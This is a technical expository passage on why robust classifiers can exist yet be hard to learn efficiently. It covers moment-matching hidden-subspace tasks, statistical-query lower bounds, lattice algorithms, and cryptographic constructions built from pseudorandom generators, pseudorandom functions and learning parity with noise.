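| Average of t⁶ | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Pattern A matches the first three moments of the Gaussian, and pattern B matches the first five. The two patterns share no values, and their closest values, 1 and √3, are about 0.73 apart.

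The values are the roots of t² − 1 and t³ − 3t, two consecutive Hermite polynomials. The product of the degree-n Hermite polynomial Hₙ with any polynomial of lower degree averages to zero under the Gaussian. With suitable probabilities on the n roots of Hₙ, the resulting distribution matches the first 2n − 1 Gaussian moments. This is because any polynomial p of degree at most 2n − 1 can be written as p = q·Hₙ + r, where q and r have degree below n. The term q·Hₙ averages to zero under the Gaussian and is zero at every root of Hₙ, so p and r have the same average under both distributions. Since r has only n coefficients, n probabilities are enough to make its two averages agree.

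For general m, Bubeck and colleagues put pattern A on the roots of the polynomial of degree m and pattern B on the roots of the polynomial of degree m + 1. The two sets of roots alternate along the line, and the distance between them is at least of order 1/√m. For m = 10, both patterns match 19 moments, and their closest values are about 0.33 apart.

Matching a fixed number of moments is not enough for hardness. In the smallest case, a learner could estimate the averages of all products of four input coordinates and detect the direction in which the fourth moment is 1 instead of 3. The number of such products is polynomial in the dimension, about d^4, or 656 billion when d = 900. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) note in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* that, more generally, a pattern that departs from the Gaussian at moment m + 1 can be found with roughly d^(m+1)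 examples and similar time. The number of matched moments therefore has to grow with the dimension for the task to be hard.

### Smoothing the points

The patterns consist of isolated points, where the ratio of their density to the Gaussian's is infinite, but the lower-bound proof needs a finite ratio. Bubeck and colleagues therefore multiply each value by √(1 − 1/m²) and add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/m². The moments that matched the Gaussian's still match because this operation leaves the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged.

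The noise rarely makes one pattern look like the other. Its standard deviation is 1/m and the gap between the patterns is of order 1/√m, or about √m standard deviations, so the probability of crossing the gap is exponentially small in m. At m = 100, the closest values are about 0.10 apart and the standard deviation is 0.01. A point must move five standard deviations to reach the midpoint, which happens about once in 1.7 million draws.

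### Hiding the pattern in k directions

The task uses an unknown k-dimensional subspace U of the d-dimensional input space, spanned by perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k. An input's projections onto these directions are independent draws from pattern A if the input is in class 0, and from pattern B if it is in class 1. In the other d − k directions, both classes are standard Gaussian noise. The hidden directions do not line up with the coordinate axes, so the pattern does not appear in any single input coordinate.

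Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart built the version with one hidden direction in 2017, for other purposes. One direction gives little robustness because the gap of order 1/√m shrinks as m grows. With k directions, the gaps combine. With overwhelming probability, at least 90% of an input's k projections lie close to the values of its own pattern. For two such inputs, one from each class, both projections are near their own patterns in at least 80% of the directions, and there they differ by order 1/√m. By Pythagoras' theorem, the inputs are at least order √(k/m) apart, so quadrupling k doubles the separation.

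Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify quickly and robustly by computing the k projections and checking which pattern most of them fit. The robust classifier is therefore easy to compute, even though it is hard to learn. The last step is to add the label signal, which gives the task an accurate but fragile linear classifier.

### What the theorem states

In the main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, ρ is the size of the label signal and γ is a small positive number that controls how many moments the patterns match. Let c stand for positive constants that do not depend on d and may differ from one line to the next. For every sufficiently small ρ and γ, there is a family of tasks, one for each hidden subspace, with these properties:

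- Almost all inputs have ℓ2 length at most of order √d.
- Each task has a classifier with adversarial loss at most 2^(−d^(cγ)) at an ℓ2 budget of order √(1/γ). From order d examples, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one with adversarial loss at most 1% at a budget of that order.
- Each task has a linear classifier with zero standard loss, and a learner can separate the classes in polynomial time.
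- For every budget ε > ρ, an SQ learner needs at least 2^(d^c) queries to find a classifier with adversarial loss at most 1%, even if the precision is as fine as 2^(−d^(cγ)).

The number of tasks in the family is exponential in a power of d. The precision in the last item is far beyond what any data set could provide. If the precision were 2^(−50), imitating a single query would take 2^100 examples, or about 10^30. The learner in the theorem gets much more precise averages than a practical learner would, and it still fails.

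Lowering γ makes the task more robust but weakens the lower bound, because the theorem then allows the learner only coarser precision. Bubeck and colleagues can raise the tolerated budget to about (log d)^0.49 by letting γ fall slowly as d grows, and their 2019 version states the result in this form.

### Why each query rules out few subspaces

The proof considers an oracle that answers each query ψ with the average of ψ under plain Gaussian noise, for both classes. This answer is valid whenever both true averages lie within τ of the Gaussian one. The same answer is valid for a great many hidden subspaces, so the learner can use it only to exclude those for which it is invalid. The proof shows that each query excludes only a tiny fraction of the family.

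For a subspace U, let r_U(x) be the class-0 density at x divided by the Gaussian density, minus 1. It measures how much more common x is in class 0 than under the Gaussian. Let E denote an average under the Gaussian. The class-0 average of ψ then differs from its Gaussian average by E[ψ·r_U]. The pairwise correlation of two subspaces U and V is E[r_U·r_V]. Suppose it is at most β when U = V, and at most η in magnitude when they differ.

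Now suppose that one query excludes q subspaces, which means that E[ψ·r_U] exceeds τ in magnitude for each of them.

1. Flip the sign of r_U where necessary, so that all q averages are positive, and add them up. The total exceeds qτ.
2. The total is also E[ψ·S], where S is the sum of the q functions ±r_U. Since ψ lies between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[ψ·S] ≤ √E[S²].
3. Expanding S² produces q terms of at most β and fewer than q² terms of at most η. It follows that q²τ² < qβ + q²η.
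4. If τ² is larger than η, this rearranges to q < β/(τ² − η).

Suppose β = 100, η = 0.00001 and τ = 0.01. Each query then excludes at most about 1.1 million subspaces because of class 0 and at most about another 1.1 million because of class 1. If the family has 2^100 members, a learner needs more than 10^23 queries to exclude half of them.

The argument requires a huge family of subspaces with tiny pairwise correlations. Such a family exists in high dimensions because random low-dimensional subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other. Bubeck and colleagues obtain exponentially many subspaces such that a unit vector in one has a projection of length at most d^(−0.49) onto any other.

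Moment matching then makes the correlations small. In the simplest case, with one hidden direction, the correlation between two directions with inner product s is a power series in s, and each matched moment removes one term. With m matched moments, the correlation is at most |s|^(m+1)·β. At s = 0.01, this bound is 10^(−8)·β for three matched moments and 10^(−40)·β for 19.

This calculation works only for one direction, so Bubeck and colleagues use a cruder one for k directions. They split each hidden direction of V into a large part perpendicular to U and a small part inside U, and expand the density in powers of the small part. Each low-order term contains the average of a coordinate's departure from the Gaussian density multiplied by some power of that coordinate, up to the m-th, and moment matching makes this average zero. The remaining terms each contain at least m + 1 small factors,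 whose product is of order d^(−cm).

Having k directions introduces a factor of m^(Ck) into both β and η, where C is another constant. To keep η small, m·log d has to exceed k·log m by a sufficient constant factor, which limits k/m to order log d/log m. Bubeck and colleagues set m to d raised to a power proportional to γ, so log d/log m is of order 1/γ. Since the separation is of order √(k/m), the theorem's budget is of order √(1/γ).

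Learning an accurate classifier is hard because it would let the learner detect the hidden subspace. If a learner found an accurate classifier f after a few queries, it could submit f itself as one more query. The average of f would be close to 0 on class 0 and close to 1 on class 1, so its Gaussian average could not be close to both. The learner would then have detected the subspace with few queries, which the counting argument rules out for all but a tiny fraction of the family. The same argument applies to a classifier only slightly better than chance, as long as its averages on the two classes differ by more than the precision allows.

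### From one faint coordinate to a faint pattern

So far the theorem concerns ℓ2 perturbations, and the label signal sits in a single coordinate. Bubeck and colleagues carry the result over to the ℓ∞ norm by multiplying every input by a Hadamard matrix H, a square matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose columns are mutually perpendicular. In four dimensions, it turns an input (ρ, y₁, y₂, y₃) into

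(ρ + y₁ + y₂ + y₃, ρ − y₁ + y₂ − y₃, ρ + y₁ − y₂ − y₃, ρ − y₁ − y₂ + y₃).

Each new coordinate contains the label signal at full strength. In this standard form of the matrix, the signal has the same sign in every coordinate. Multiplying some rows by −1 makes it −ρ in those coordinates and +ρ in the rest. A linear classifier can recover the signal by undoing these sign flips and averaging the coordinates. In the example, the average of the four coordinates is exactly ρ because the y terms cancel.

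The signal is much fainter than before relative to the values it is added to. With 1,024 coordinates, each new coordinate is a sum of about a thousand terms of typical size 1, so its typical size is 32, and a signal of ρ = 0.01 is about 1/3200 of that. An adversary who may change each coordinate by 0.01 can still subtract the whole pattern.

Random noise of the same size now causes almost no errors, although it made the single-coordinate classifier err a quarter of the time. If each of the 1,024 coordinates receives independent noise, uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0002, while the threshold is 0.005 away. After the transform, as with images, a faint pattern spread over the whole input therefore fools the classifier, but random noise of equal strength does not.

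The robust classifier also remains robust after the transform. Multiplying by H increases every vector's ℓ2 norm by a factor of √d, where d now includes the label coordinate. An adversary who changes each of the d transformed coordinates by at most M makes an ℓ2 change of at most M√d. Undoing the transform shrinks this to at most M, which the original classifier tolerates. The guaranteed ℓ∞ budget after the transform therefore equals the ℓ2 budget before it, while the typical size of a coordinate has grown from 1 to √d.

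### How large a perturbation the task tolerates

The perturbations that the robust classifier provably withstands are small compared with the input. For d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour picture, (log d)^0.49 is about 3.4, or about 0.9% of the typical input length of √d ≈ 388. In a trillion dimensions, it would be about 5, against an input length of one million. Perturbations of under 1% can still matter. The change that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon had an ℓ2 length of only about 2.7, although pixel values are on a different scale.

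The theorem gives growth rates without specifying constants, so these figures illustrate the formula but prove nothing about pictures of this size. For example, if m were exactly d^γ, reaching m = 100 with γ = 0.1 would take 10^20 dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues left open how large the tolerated budget could grow before an efficient learner could find a robust classifier. Cryptographic constructions later raised this budget to order √d, the largest possible.

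The hardness result holds for arbitrarily small perturbation budgets. A classifier robust to perturbations of length 3 may exist even though SQ learners cannot find one that withstands perturbations of length 0.001.

### Where SQ hardness fails

Some problems that no SQ learner can solve efficiently are easy for other algorithms. The standard example is learning a parity function from examples without errors. Any two different parity functions agree on half of all inputs, so averages give almost no information about which one is correct, and an SQ learner needs exponentially many queries. But each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations with roughly as many examples as there are bits. If a small share of the labels is wrong, elimination fails, and no efficient algorithm is believed to exist.

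In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the only known exceptions with exponential SQ hardness involved linear equations of this kind, over finite number systems. Their own task uses real numbers, so they thought a polynomial-time algorithm for it "would be a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

Three years later, two groups found efficient algorithms for close relatives of the task. In the general problem, called non-Gaussian component analysis, the data are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, which the learner must find. Diakonikolas and Kane solved it for patterns made of isolated points, as did Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*. Both groups used the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a lattice (the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors).

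The method is simplest when every projection onto the hidden direction v is a whole number.

1. Draw d + 1 inputs x₁, …, x_(d+1). Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, c₁x₁ + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, whose coefficients are easy to compute.
2. The unknown projections nᵢ = v·xᵢ satisfy the same relation. The learner therefore knows that c₁n₁ + … + c_(d+1)n_(d+1) = 0 and that all the nᵢ are whole numbers.
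3. Small whole numbers almost never satisfy such a relation by accident. LLL finds the ones that do, up to a common multiple.
4. With the nᵢ known, the equations v·xᵢ = nᵢ determine v.

This uses the exact values of individual examples, which averaging loses. Zadik and colleagues solve several problems this way, including pattern A from the table above, with values ±1, planted in one direction without smoothing. Their algorithm needs d + 1 examples, while the best earlier polynomial-time methods needed about d². Diakonikolas and Kane allow projections that are whole-number combinations of several known real numbers, so the projections can be the roots of Hermite polynomials.

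Zadik and colleagues pointed out that these algorithms did not contradict any SQ lower bound known at the time, because those bounds required smoothed patterns. In *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) then proved that moment matching alone makes the problem hard for SQ algorithms, with one hidden direction or several, even if the pattern consists of isolated points. On such patterns, an SQ learner needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that improves exponentially with the number of matched moments. LLL solves the same problem in polynomial time from order d examples, however many moments match. There are therefore real-valued exceptions to SQ hardness, and the 2018 remark about finite number systems is out of date.

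### Whether the noise is enough

The smoothing step separates the task of Bubeck and colleagues from these exceptions. The guarantee of Diakonikolas and Kane requires the projections to lie within about 2^(−Cd) of their exact values, for some constant C, and patterns built from many different real numbers must be even more exact. In the task, the projections deviate by about 1/m, where m is a small power of d. At d = 900, with C = 1 and m = 100, the allowed deviation is about 10^(−271), while the deviation in the task is about 0.01.

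The limitation comes from LLL, which can return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one. Larger noise makes the true solution indistinguishable from accidental ones of this length. Zadik and colleagues write that their algorithm would break down under noise of inverse-polynomial size. The task has noise of this size, so neither algorithm solves it.

The failure of two algorithms is weak evidence that all others fail. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) gave much stronger evidence in *Continuous LWE*. They studied data that form thin, evenly spaced parallel layers along a hidden direction, like a stack of pancakes. An efficient algorithm that could tell such data from plain Gaussian noise would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case lattice problems, which cryptographers believe is intractable. The result holds when the ratio of layer thickness to spacing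 is any inverse polynomial in d, and it extends to many hidden directions. Bruna and colleagues present it as an answer to Bubeck and colleagues' open question about hardness beyond the SQ model.

The two tasks differ in the spacing and density of their layers. Bubeck and colleagues place the layers at the roots of Hermite polynomials, which are only roughly evenly spaced. Bruna and colleagues need at least order √d layers per unit of length, while the Hermite patterns have order √m, a much smaller power of d. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) removed most of the difference in density. It proved hardness for a density of d^a with any constant a > 0, assuming that learning with errors, the problem behind much of modern lattice cryptography, has no polynomial-time solution. No published reduction covers the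 Hermite spacing, but the evenly spaced version is close enough to make a general efficient algorithm for the original task unlikely.

Evenly spaced layers also give a classification task directly. In the data of Bruna and colleagues, each input comes with a number that indicates, up to noise, where its projection falls between two layers. Inputs whose number is near 0 form class 0, and those whose number is near 1/2 form class 1, so the layers of one class lie midway between the layers of the other. If the data were plain noise with unrelated numbers, no classifier could beat chance, so a successful learner would distinguish the layered data from noise and solve the lattice problem. Bruna and colleagues note that the separation between layers can reach order 1 with order d hidden directions. At the lower density of Gupte and colleagues, the same argument would give a separation of order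 d^(1/2 − a), far above (log d)^0.49. The small budget in the SQ theorem thus appears to come from its proof technique and its use of extremely precise queries, rather than from hidden patterns themselves.

Other researchers have studied the problem for other restricted classes of algorithms. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) covers a powerful family of methods based on convex optimisation. In *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) considered every test that computes a low-degree polynomial of all the data and compares it with a threshold. With m matched moments, such a test needs either close to d^(m/4) examples or a degree that grows as a power of d. They also found patterns on which these tests succeed with about d^(m/4) examples, where the SQ bounds had suggested d^(m/2). For 20 matched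 moments, that is d⁵ rather than d¹⁰. The SQ bounds therefore overestimate the data needed for these patterns, but both d^(m/4) and d^(m/2) exceed every polynomial in d once m grows with d.

Predictions from restricted models can also be wrong for problems with noise. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) describes a problem in which a small share of the data lies on a subspace of very low dimension, such as a line. Low-degree polynomials cannot detect this, but a simple search for a few almost linearly dependent examples can, in polynomial time and despite noise. Most earlier failures of the low-degree method had involved algorithms that break under a little noise. The search would not help with the task of Bubeck and colleagues, because its inputs spread over all d dimensions and do not concentrate on a small subspace. Jia and Vijayaraghavan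 draw the same distinction and describe non-Gaussian component analysis as still believed to be hard.

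## Cryptographic versions of the hard-to-learn task

The hardness proof for the hidden-subspace task covers only SQ algorithms, and the task's robust classifier provably withstands only small perturbations. In November 2018, six months after proposing the task, Bubeck and colleagues addressed both weaknesses with a new one built from cryptography. Cryptographers design problems that are easy for anyone with a secret key and intractable for everyone else, so their tools suit a task in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. However, the new task's hardness depends on an unproved assumption.

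### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. More precisely, suppose an efficient algorithm receives either a generator output or a uniformly random string of the same length n, with equal probability, and must guess which. Its chance of being right can exceed 1/2 only by a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than any inverse power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n².

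Generator outputs are statistically far from random. A generator that turns n/2 bits into n bits has at most 2^(n/2) different outputs, a tiny fraction of the 2^n possible strings. Anyone with unlimited time could run it on every seed and check whether a given string appears. The generator is secure only because this search takes exponential time and no efficient alternative is known.

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on random inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of cryptography depends on them.

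### Uniform strings against generator outputs

The definition of a generator describes a classification task. In the warm-up example of Bubeck and colleagues, class 0 consists of uniformly random n-bit strings, and class 1 consists of generator outputs for random seeds of n/2 bits. No efficient classifier does noticeably better than chance, even on unperturbed inputs and even if its designer knows exactly how the generator works. They use this as an example of a task for which every robust classifier takes too long to run.

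They state that a robust classifier exists by "a simple volume argument", which goes as follows. The strings that differ from a given string in at most r bits form a Hamming ball of radius r. For r up to n/2, such a ball contains at most 2^(H(r/n)·n) strings, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Balls around all 2^(n/2) generator outputs therefore cover at most a fraction 2^((H(r/n) − 1/2)·n) of all strings. This fraction shrinks exponentially with n for any fixed ratio r/n below 0.11, because H(0.11) is just below 1/2.

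For n = 1,000, there are at most 2^500 generator outputs. The ball of radius 100 around each output contains at most 2^469 strings, so the balls together cover at most 2^969 of the 2^1000 strings, or about one in two billion. A random string is therefore almost certain to differ from every generator output in more than 100 bits.

A classifier can withstand up to 50 flipped bits if it outputs 1 when some generator output lies within 50 bits of its input, and 0 otherwise. After the flips, a generator output is still within 50 bits of where it started, and a random string is almost always still more than 50 bits from every output, so the classifier labels both correctly. The tolerance is half the radius because the adversary can attack both classes. For general n it approaches 0.055n. In the ℓ2 norm, where the adversary may also change bits by fractions, the same argument gives a tolerance of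 up to about 0.16√n. No two inputs are more than √n apart, so this is the largest possible order of growth, which Bubeck and colleagues call maximally robust.

Stretching the seed further raises the tolerance. If the seed is a tenth as long as the output, the tolerance rises from 5.5% of the bits to about 15.8%. It can never exceed a quarter by much, because two unrelated random strings differ in about half of their bits, and an adversary who may flip a quarter of a string's bits can turn either one into the same string halfway between them.

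Adding a label bit makes the task easy on clean inputs, but every efficient classifier has an adversarial loss of about one half or more. Nakkiran later obtained the same result from average-case hard functions, without a cryptographic assumption.

### The Blum–Blum–Shub generator and its trapdoor

To build a task that is hard to learn but not hard to compute, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. They chose the one that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published in 1986.

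Let N = pq, where p and q are large, distinct primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A quadratic residue modulo N is the remainder when a perfect square is divided by N. Every quadratic residue that is not a multiple of p or q has four square roots modulo N, exactly one of which is itself a quadratic residue. The seed determines a starting residue x₀. The generator repeatedly replaces the current number with its square root modulo N that is a quadratic residue, producing x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and outputs the parity of each (1 if odd, 0 if even).

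With p = 7 and q = 11, N is 77. If x₀ = 4, the four square roots are 2, 9, 68 and 75, of which only 9 is a quadratic residue. The next numbers are 25 and 16, since 25² leaves remainder 9 when divided by 77 and 16² leaves remainder 25. The parities of 9, 25 and 16 are 1, 1 and 0. With N this small, the sequence returns to 4 at the next step.

In the classification task, class 1 inputs consist of a random seed followed by the parities it generates, and class 0 inputs are uniformly random strings of the same length. Anyone who knows p and q can take the square roots. The right root of x modulo p is x^((p+1)/4) mod p, the same formula works for q, and the Chinese remainder theorem combines the two results. A classifier with p and q can therefore recompute the parities from the seed and compare them with the rest of the input. If there are 1,000 parities, a random string passes this test with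 probability 2^(−1000).

Without the factors of N, the task is hard under the quadratic residuosity assumption. An efficient test called the Jacobi symbol can show that half of all numbers are not quadratic residues modulo N. Half of the remaining numbers are residues, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which ones noticeably better than by guessing.

An algorithm that predicted the parities would violate this assumption:

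1. Take a number x that passes the Jacobi test. Because of the form of p and q, exactly one of x and N − x is a quadratic residue.
2. Both have the same square modulo N, so the generator moves from x² to whichever of them is a residue.
3. N is odd, so one of x and N − x is odd and the other is even. The parity of the generator's next number therefore reveals whether x is a residue.

In the example, 9 and 68 both square to 4 modulo 77. If a predictor labels the number after 4 as odd, it has identified 9 as the residue.

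The predictor may also need a seed and some earlier parities as input. These are easy to supply without the factors, because the earlier numbers in the sequence are repeated squares of x². So nobody can efficiently predict the next parity, even if they know the seed. By a standard theorem of Andrew Yao, strings whose bits are unpredictable in this sense are indistinguishable from random ones.

Bubeck and colleagues listed these properties for the family of tasks, with one task for each pair of primes of about n bits:

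- A learner with unlimited computing time needs only order n examples, because the factors take order n bits to write down.
- Every task has a maximally robust classifier, which is efficient for anyone who knows the factors.
- Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than chance on every task in the family.
- With an added label coordinate, an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but no polynomial-time learner achieves an adversarial loss noticeably below one half on every task, however small the budget.

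An efficient factoring algorithm would refute the assumption. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers of this kind, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Rumours soon followed that RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring, was broken altogether, but these were false according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A cheaper attack at one key length does not contradict the assumption, which is about how the computation needed for factoring grows with key length.

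### Why the trapdoor tolerates only a few flips

The second property on the list turned out to be unproven. Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that knowing the factors lets a classifier recognise an exact generator output but not a damaged one. If the adversary flips one bit of the seed, the classifier starts from a different number and computes an unrelated sequence of parities. About half of these parities disagree with the input, as they would for a random string.

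Flipping some of the parities does little harm, because the classifier can accept an input when most of the parities agree. But the seed has to be exactly right, and the adversary can choose to flip bits in the seed.

The only known remedy is exhaustive search. To tolerate c flips, the classifier tests every string within c flips of its input and outputs class 1 if any of them passes. For an n-bit input, this takes on the order of n^c tests. When n = 1,000, the search covers 1,001 strings for one flip, about 500,000 for two and 167 million for three. Tolerating ten flips would require about 3 × 10^23 tests, and tolerating 50, as an unlimited classifier did in the warm-up, would require about 10^85.

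The classifier is efficient for any fixed c, because n^c is then a polynomial, but if c grows with n, however slowly, the running time exceeds every polynomial. The efficient classifier is therefore known to tolerate only a constant number of flips, a share of the input that approaches zero as the input gets longer. This is asymptotically less than the (log d)^0.49 of the hidden-subspace task.

A cleverer use of the factors might do better, but one appears hard to find. Degwekar and colleagues describe the generator in its more common form, which squares instead of taking roots. It outputs the parities and then the full final number, which plays the role of the seed. They ask whether the factors would still help if an adversary deleted the final number but left all the parities intact. They call this a long-standing open question in computational number theory, and say that tolerating a growing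 number of arbitrary flips is a harder version of it.

Research on a related generator, designed by Silvio Micali and Claus-Peter Schnorr, illustrates the difficulty. An international standard recommends fixed values of N for it, and whoever chose them could have kept the factors. In *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, Davis, Green and colleagues (2023) investigated whether knowing the factors would break the generator. They found neither a general attack nor a proof that none exists. Knowing the factors makes the generator's basic operation easy to invert, but each output reveals only part of the number to be inverted. Davis and colleagues also proved that the design stays secure if one replaces this operation with an ideal random permutation that everyone can invert, so an attack would have to exploit the operation's algebraic structure.

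In the 2019 conference version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the problem and accepted Degwekar and colleagues' proposal to fix it by protecting the input with an error-correcting code.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code turns a message of n bits into a longer codeword of m bits, and the codewords of different messages differ in many places. A decoding algorithm recovers the message from any string close enough to its codeword. Gourdeau and colleagues use a simple code that repeats each bit, but it fails if the adversary flips a few copies of the same bit. Better codes make every bit of the codeword depend on many bits of the message. Venkatesan Guruswami and Piotr Indyk constructed codes that can be encoded and decoded efficiently and correct any fraction of flipped bits below a quarter, with m only a constant multiple of n. Degwekar and colleagues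 use one that corrects m/8 flips.

Encoding the inputs of the Blum–Blum–Shub task with such a code makes robust classification possible for a classifier that knows the factors. The classifier first decodes its input, which undoes the adversary's changes to the seed and parities, and then runs the exact test. The task remains hard to learn because anyone can do the encoding. If a learner could classify the encoded strings, anyone could use it to tell whether a string of unknown origin came from the generator by encoding the string and classifying the result.

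### A pseudorandom function inside a code

A code makes the trapdoor generator unnecessary. Degwekar and colleagues gave a construction that assumes only that one-way functions exist, a much weaker assumption than the hardness of a particular factoring problem.

Their construction uses a pseudorandom function, which is a family of efficiently computable functions F_k, one for each secret key k, that map a string x to a single bit. No efficient algorithm can tell F_k from a function whose values are independent coin tosses, even if it can query F_k at any points. Unlike a pseudorandom generator, which produces one long string, a pseudorandom function gives access to exponentially many random-looking bits, each quick to compute.

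Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such a function from any generator that doubles the length of its seed. The function uses the key as the first seed and runs the generator once for each bit of x. After each run, it keeps the left half of the output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and uses that half as the next seed. For a 127-bit x, the 127 runs end at one of 2^127 possible endpoints, and F_k(x) is one bit of the final string.

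The classification task has one version for each key. For a random x,

- class 0 inputs are (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)));
- class 1 inputs are (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))).

For example, if x is 0110 and F_k(x) is 1, the encoded message is 01101 for class 0 and 01100 for class 1. Since x is random, anyone who cannot compute F_k(x) learns nothing about the class from the last bit.

On clean inputs the task is trivial, because the first bit is the label.

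A classifier with the key is also robust. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to recover (x, b), computes F_k(x), and outputs 0 if b = F_k(x) and 1 otherwise. As long as the adversary flips at most m/8 bits, decoding recovers the original message, so the classifier has zero adversarial loss at this budget. It also runs in polynomial time.

The adversary can defeat a learner that lacks the key just by setting the first bit to 0. A learner that did better than chance on the resulting inputs could predict a pseudorandom function.

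1. Ask for the value of F_k at many random points. For each point, choose a class at random and construct a labelled example of it.
2. Run the learner on these examples to obtain a classifier.
3. For a new point x, choose a random bit b and give the classifier the input (0, Encode(x, b)). If it answers class 0, predict that F_k(x) = b. If it answers class 1, predict the opposite bit.

The prediction is correct whenever the classifier is correct. If the function's values were coin tosses, the value at a new point would be independent of everything the learner had seen, and the prediction would be correct exactly half the time. A noticeably higher success rate would therefore distinguish F_k from a random function, which no efficient algorithm can do. The new point could be one of the training points, but with a million examples and a 127-bit x, the probability of this is below 10^(−32).

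A single flipped bit makes the problem intractable for every efficient learner, while a classifier with the key withstands m/8 flips, or 1,000 flips for m = 8,000. If the adversary may also change bits by fractions, the classifier can first round each coordinate to 0 or 1. The adversary must then change a coordinate by at least 1/2 to flip it, so the classifier tolerates a change with ℓ2 norm √(m/32), or about 16 for this m. A codeword with equal numbers of 0s and 1s has a norm of about 63. The tolerated change is a quarter of the input's norm, compared with less than 1% in the hidden-subspace example with 150,528 coordinates.

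Better codes bring the tolerance close to m/4. Degwekar and colleagues suggest that list decoding, which returns several candidate messages instead of one, could raise it to nearly m/2, but they give no formal construction. List decoding may help against random noise, but it cannot protect against every change within the budget. Typical inputs from the two classes differ in at most about half their bits, so the adversary could again move both to a string halfway between them.

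In this task, the perturbation only removes the label bit, and all the difficulty lies in the base task. A learner cannot even work out what the two classes look like, because producing a new example of class 0 requires the value of F_k at a new point. Robust learning can be hard even without this obstacle. In another construction by Degwekar and colleagues, a learner can find out everything about the clean data and still fail under perturbation.

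### Codewords with every bit flipped

This construction uses a linear code, the set of all bit strings, called codewords, that satisfy a given list of parity checks. Each check requires the number of 1s in certain positions to be even. The construction adds no label bit. Class 0 consists of random codewords, and class 1 consists of random codewords with every bit flipped, which is equivalent to adding the all-ones string modulo 2.

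A small example is the code with codewords 0000, 0110, 1011 and 1101. Each has an even number of 1s in its first three positions. Flipping every bit gives 1111, 1001, 0100 and 0010, which each have an odd number of 1s in those positions, so this parity check classifies every input correctly.

More generally, any check on an odd number of positions separates the classes, because flipping an odd number of bits changes their parity. A learner can find such a check by Gaussian elimination, using slightly more codewords than the code has dimensions. It can also recover all the checks and generate any number of new examples of either class.

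These checks are extremely fragile. For a long random code, a check found by elimination typically involves about half of all the positions, and an adversary who flips any one of them reverses the answer. Even a single flip at a random position hits one of them about half the time, which reduces the classifier to chance. The check serves as a label signal here, but it is a relation between millions of bits rather than one additional coordinate.

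A robust classifier needs checks that involve few positions, so that each flip affects only a few checks. Degwekar and colleagues hide such checks in a code with m = 8n positions and 2n checks in all. The trapdoor is a set of n sparse checks, each on t positions, where t is an odd number close to √n/3. A classifier given these checks evaluates all n and takes a majority vote.

1. On an unperturbed codeword, every sparse check is even. If every bit is flipped, every sparse check is odd, since t is odd.
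2. With overwhelming probability, no position appears in more than t of the sparse checks, so one flip spoils at most t of them.
3. An adversary who flips √n bits therefore spoils at most √n × √n/3 = n/3 of the n checks. At least two thirds are still right, and so is the majority.

With n = 1,000,000, inputs have 8,000,000 bits and each sparse check involves 331 positions. An adversary who flips 1,000 bits can spoil at most 331,000 of the million checks.

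### Learning parity with noise

The hardness proof relies on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption. In LPN, a random selection from a list of random bit strings is added together modulo 2, and a small share of the bits in the result are flipped at random. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given the list and the noisy result, can distinguish that result from a uniformly random string. Without the flips, Gaussian elimination could quickly tell them apart.

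Degwekar and colleagues use the LPN assumption twice. One use is to hide the trapdoor. They start with n random checks and disguise each sparse check, a string with only t ones, by adding to it the sum of a random selection of the n checks. This is the same as flipping t bits of that sum. Under the LPN assumption, the disguised checks look like random ones, so the whole code looks like a random linear code.

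The adversary then flips t randomly chosen bits of each input. Under the same assumption, a noisy codeword of a random code looks like a uniformly random string. Flipping every bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string, so noisy inputs from class 1 look uniformly random too. No efficient learner can tell the two classes apart noticeably better than chance, even though it knows the distribution of the clean data completely.

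In the codeword task, the adversary's changes are random noise, and they defeat every efficiently learned classifier. Image classifiers usually withstand random noise, so the task is a poor model of them in this respect. The simple classifier in the pseudorandom-function task also withstands a few random bit flips, because they almost never hit the label bit.

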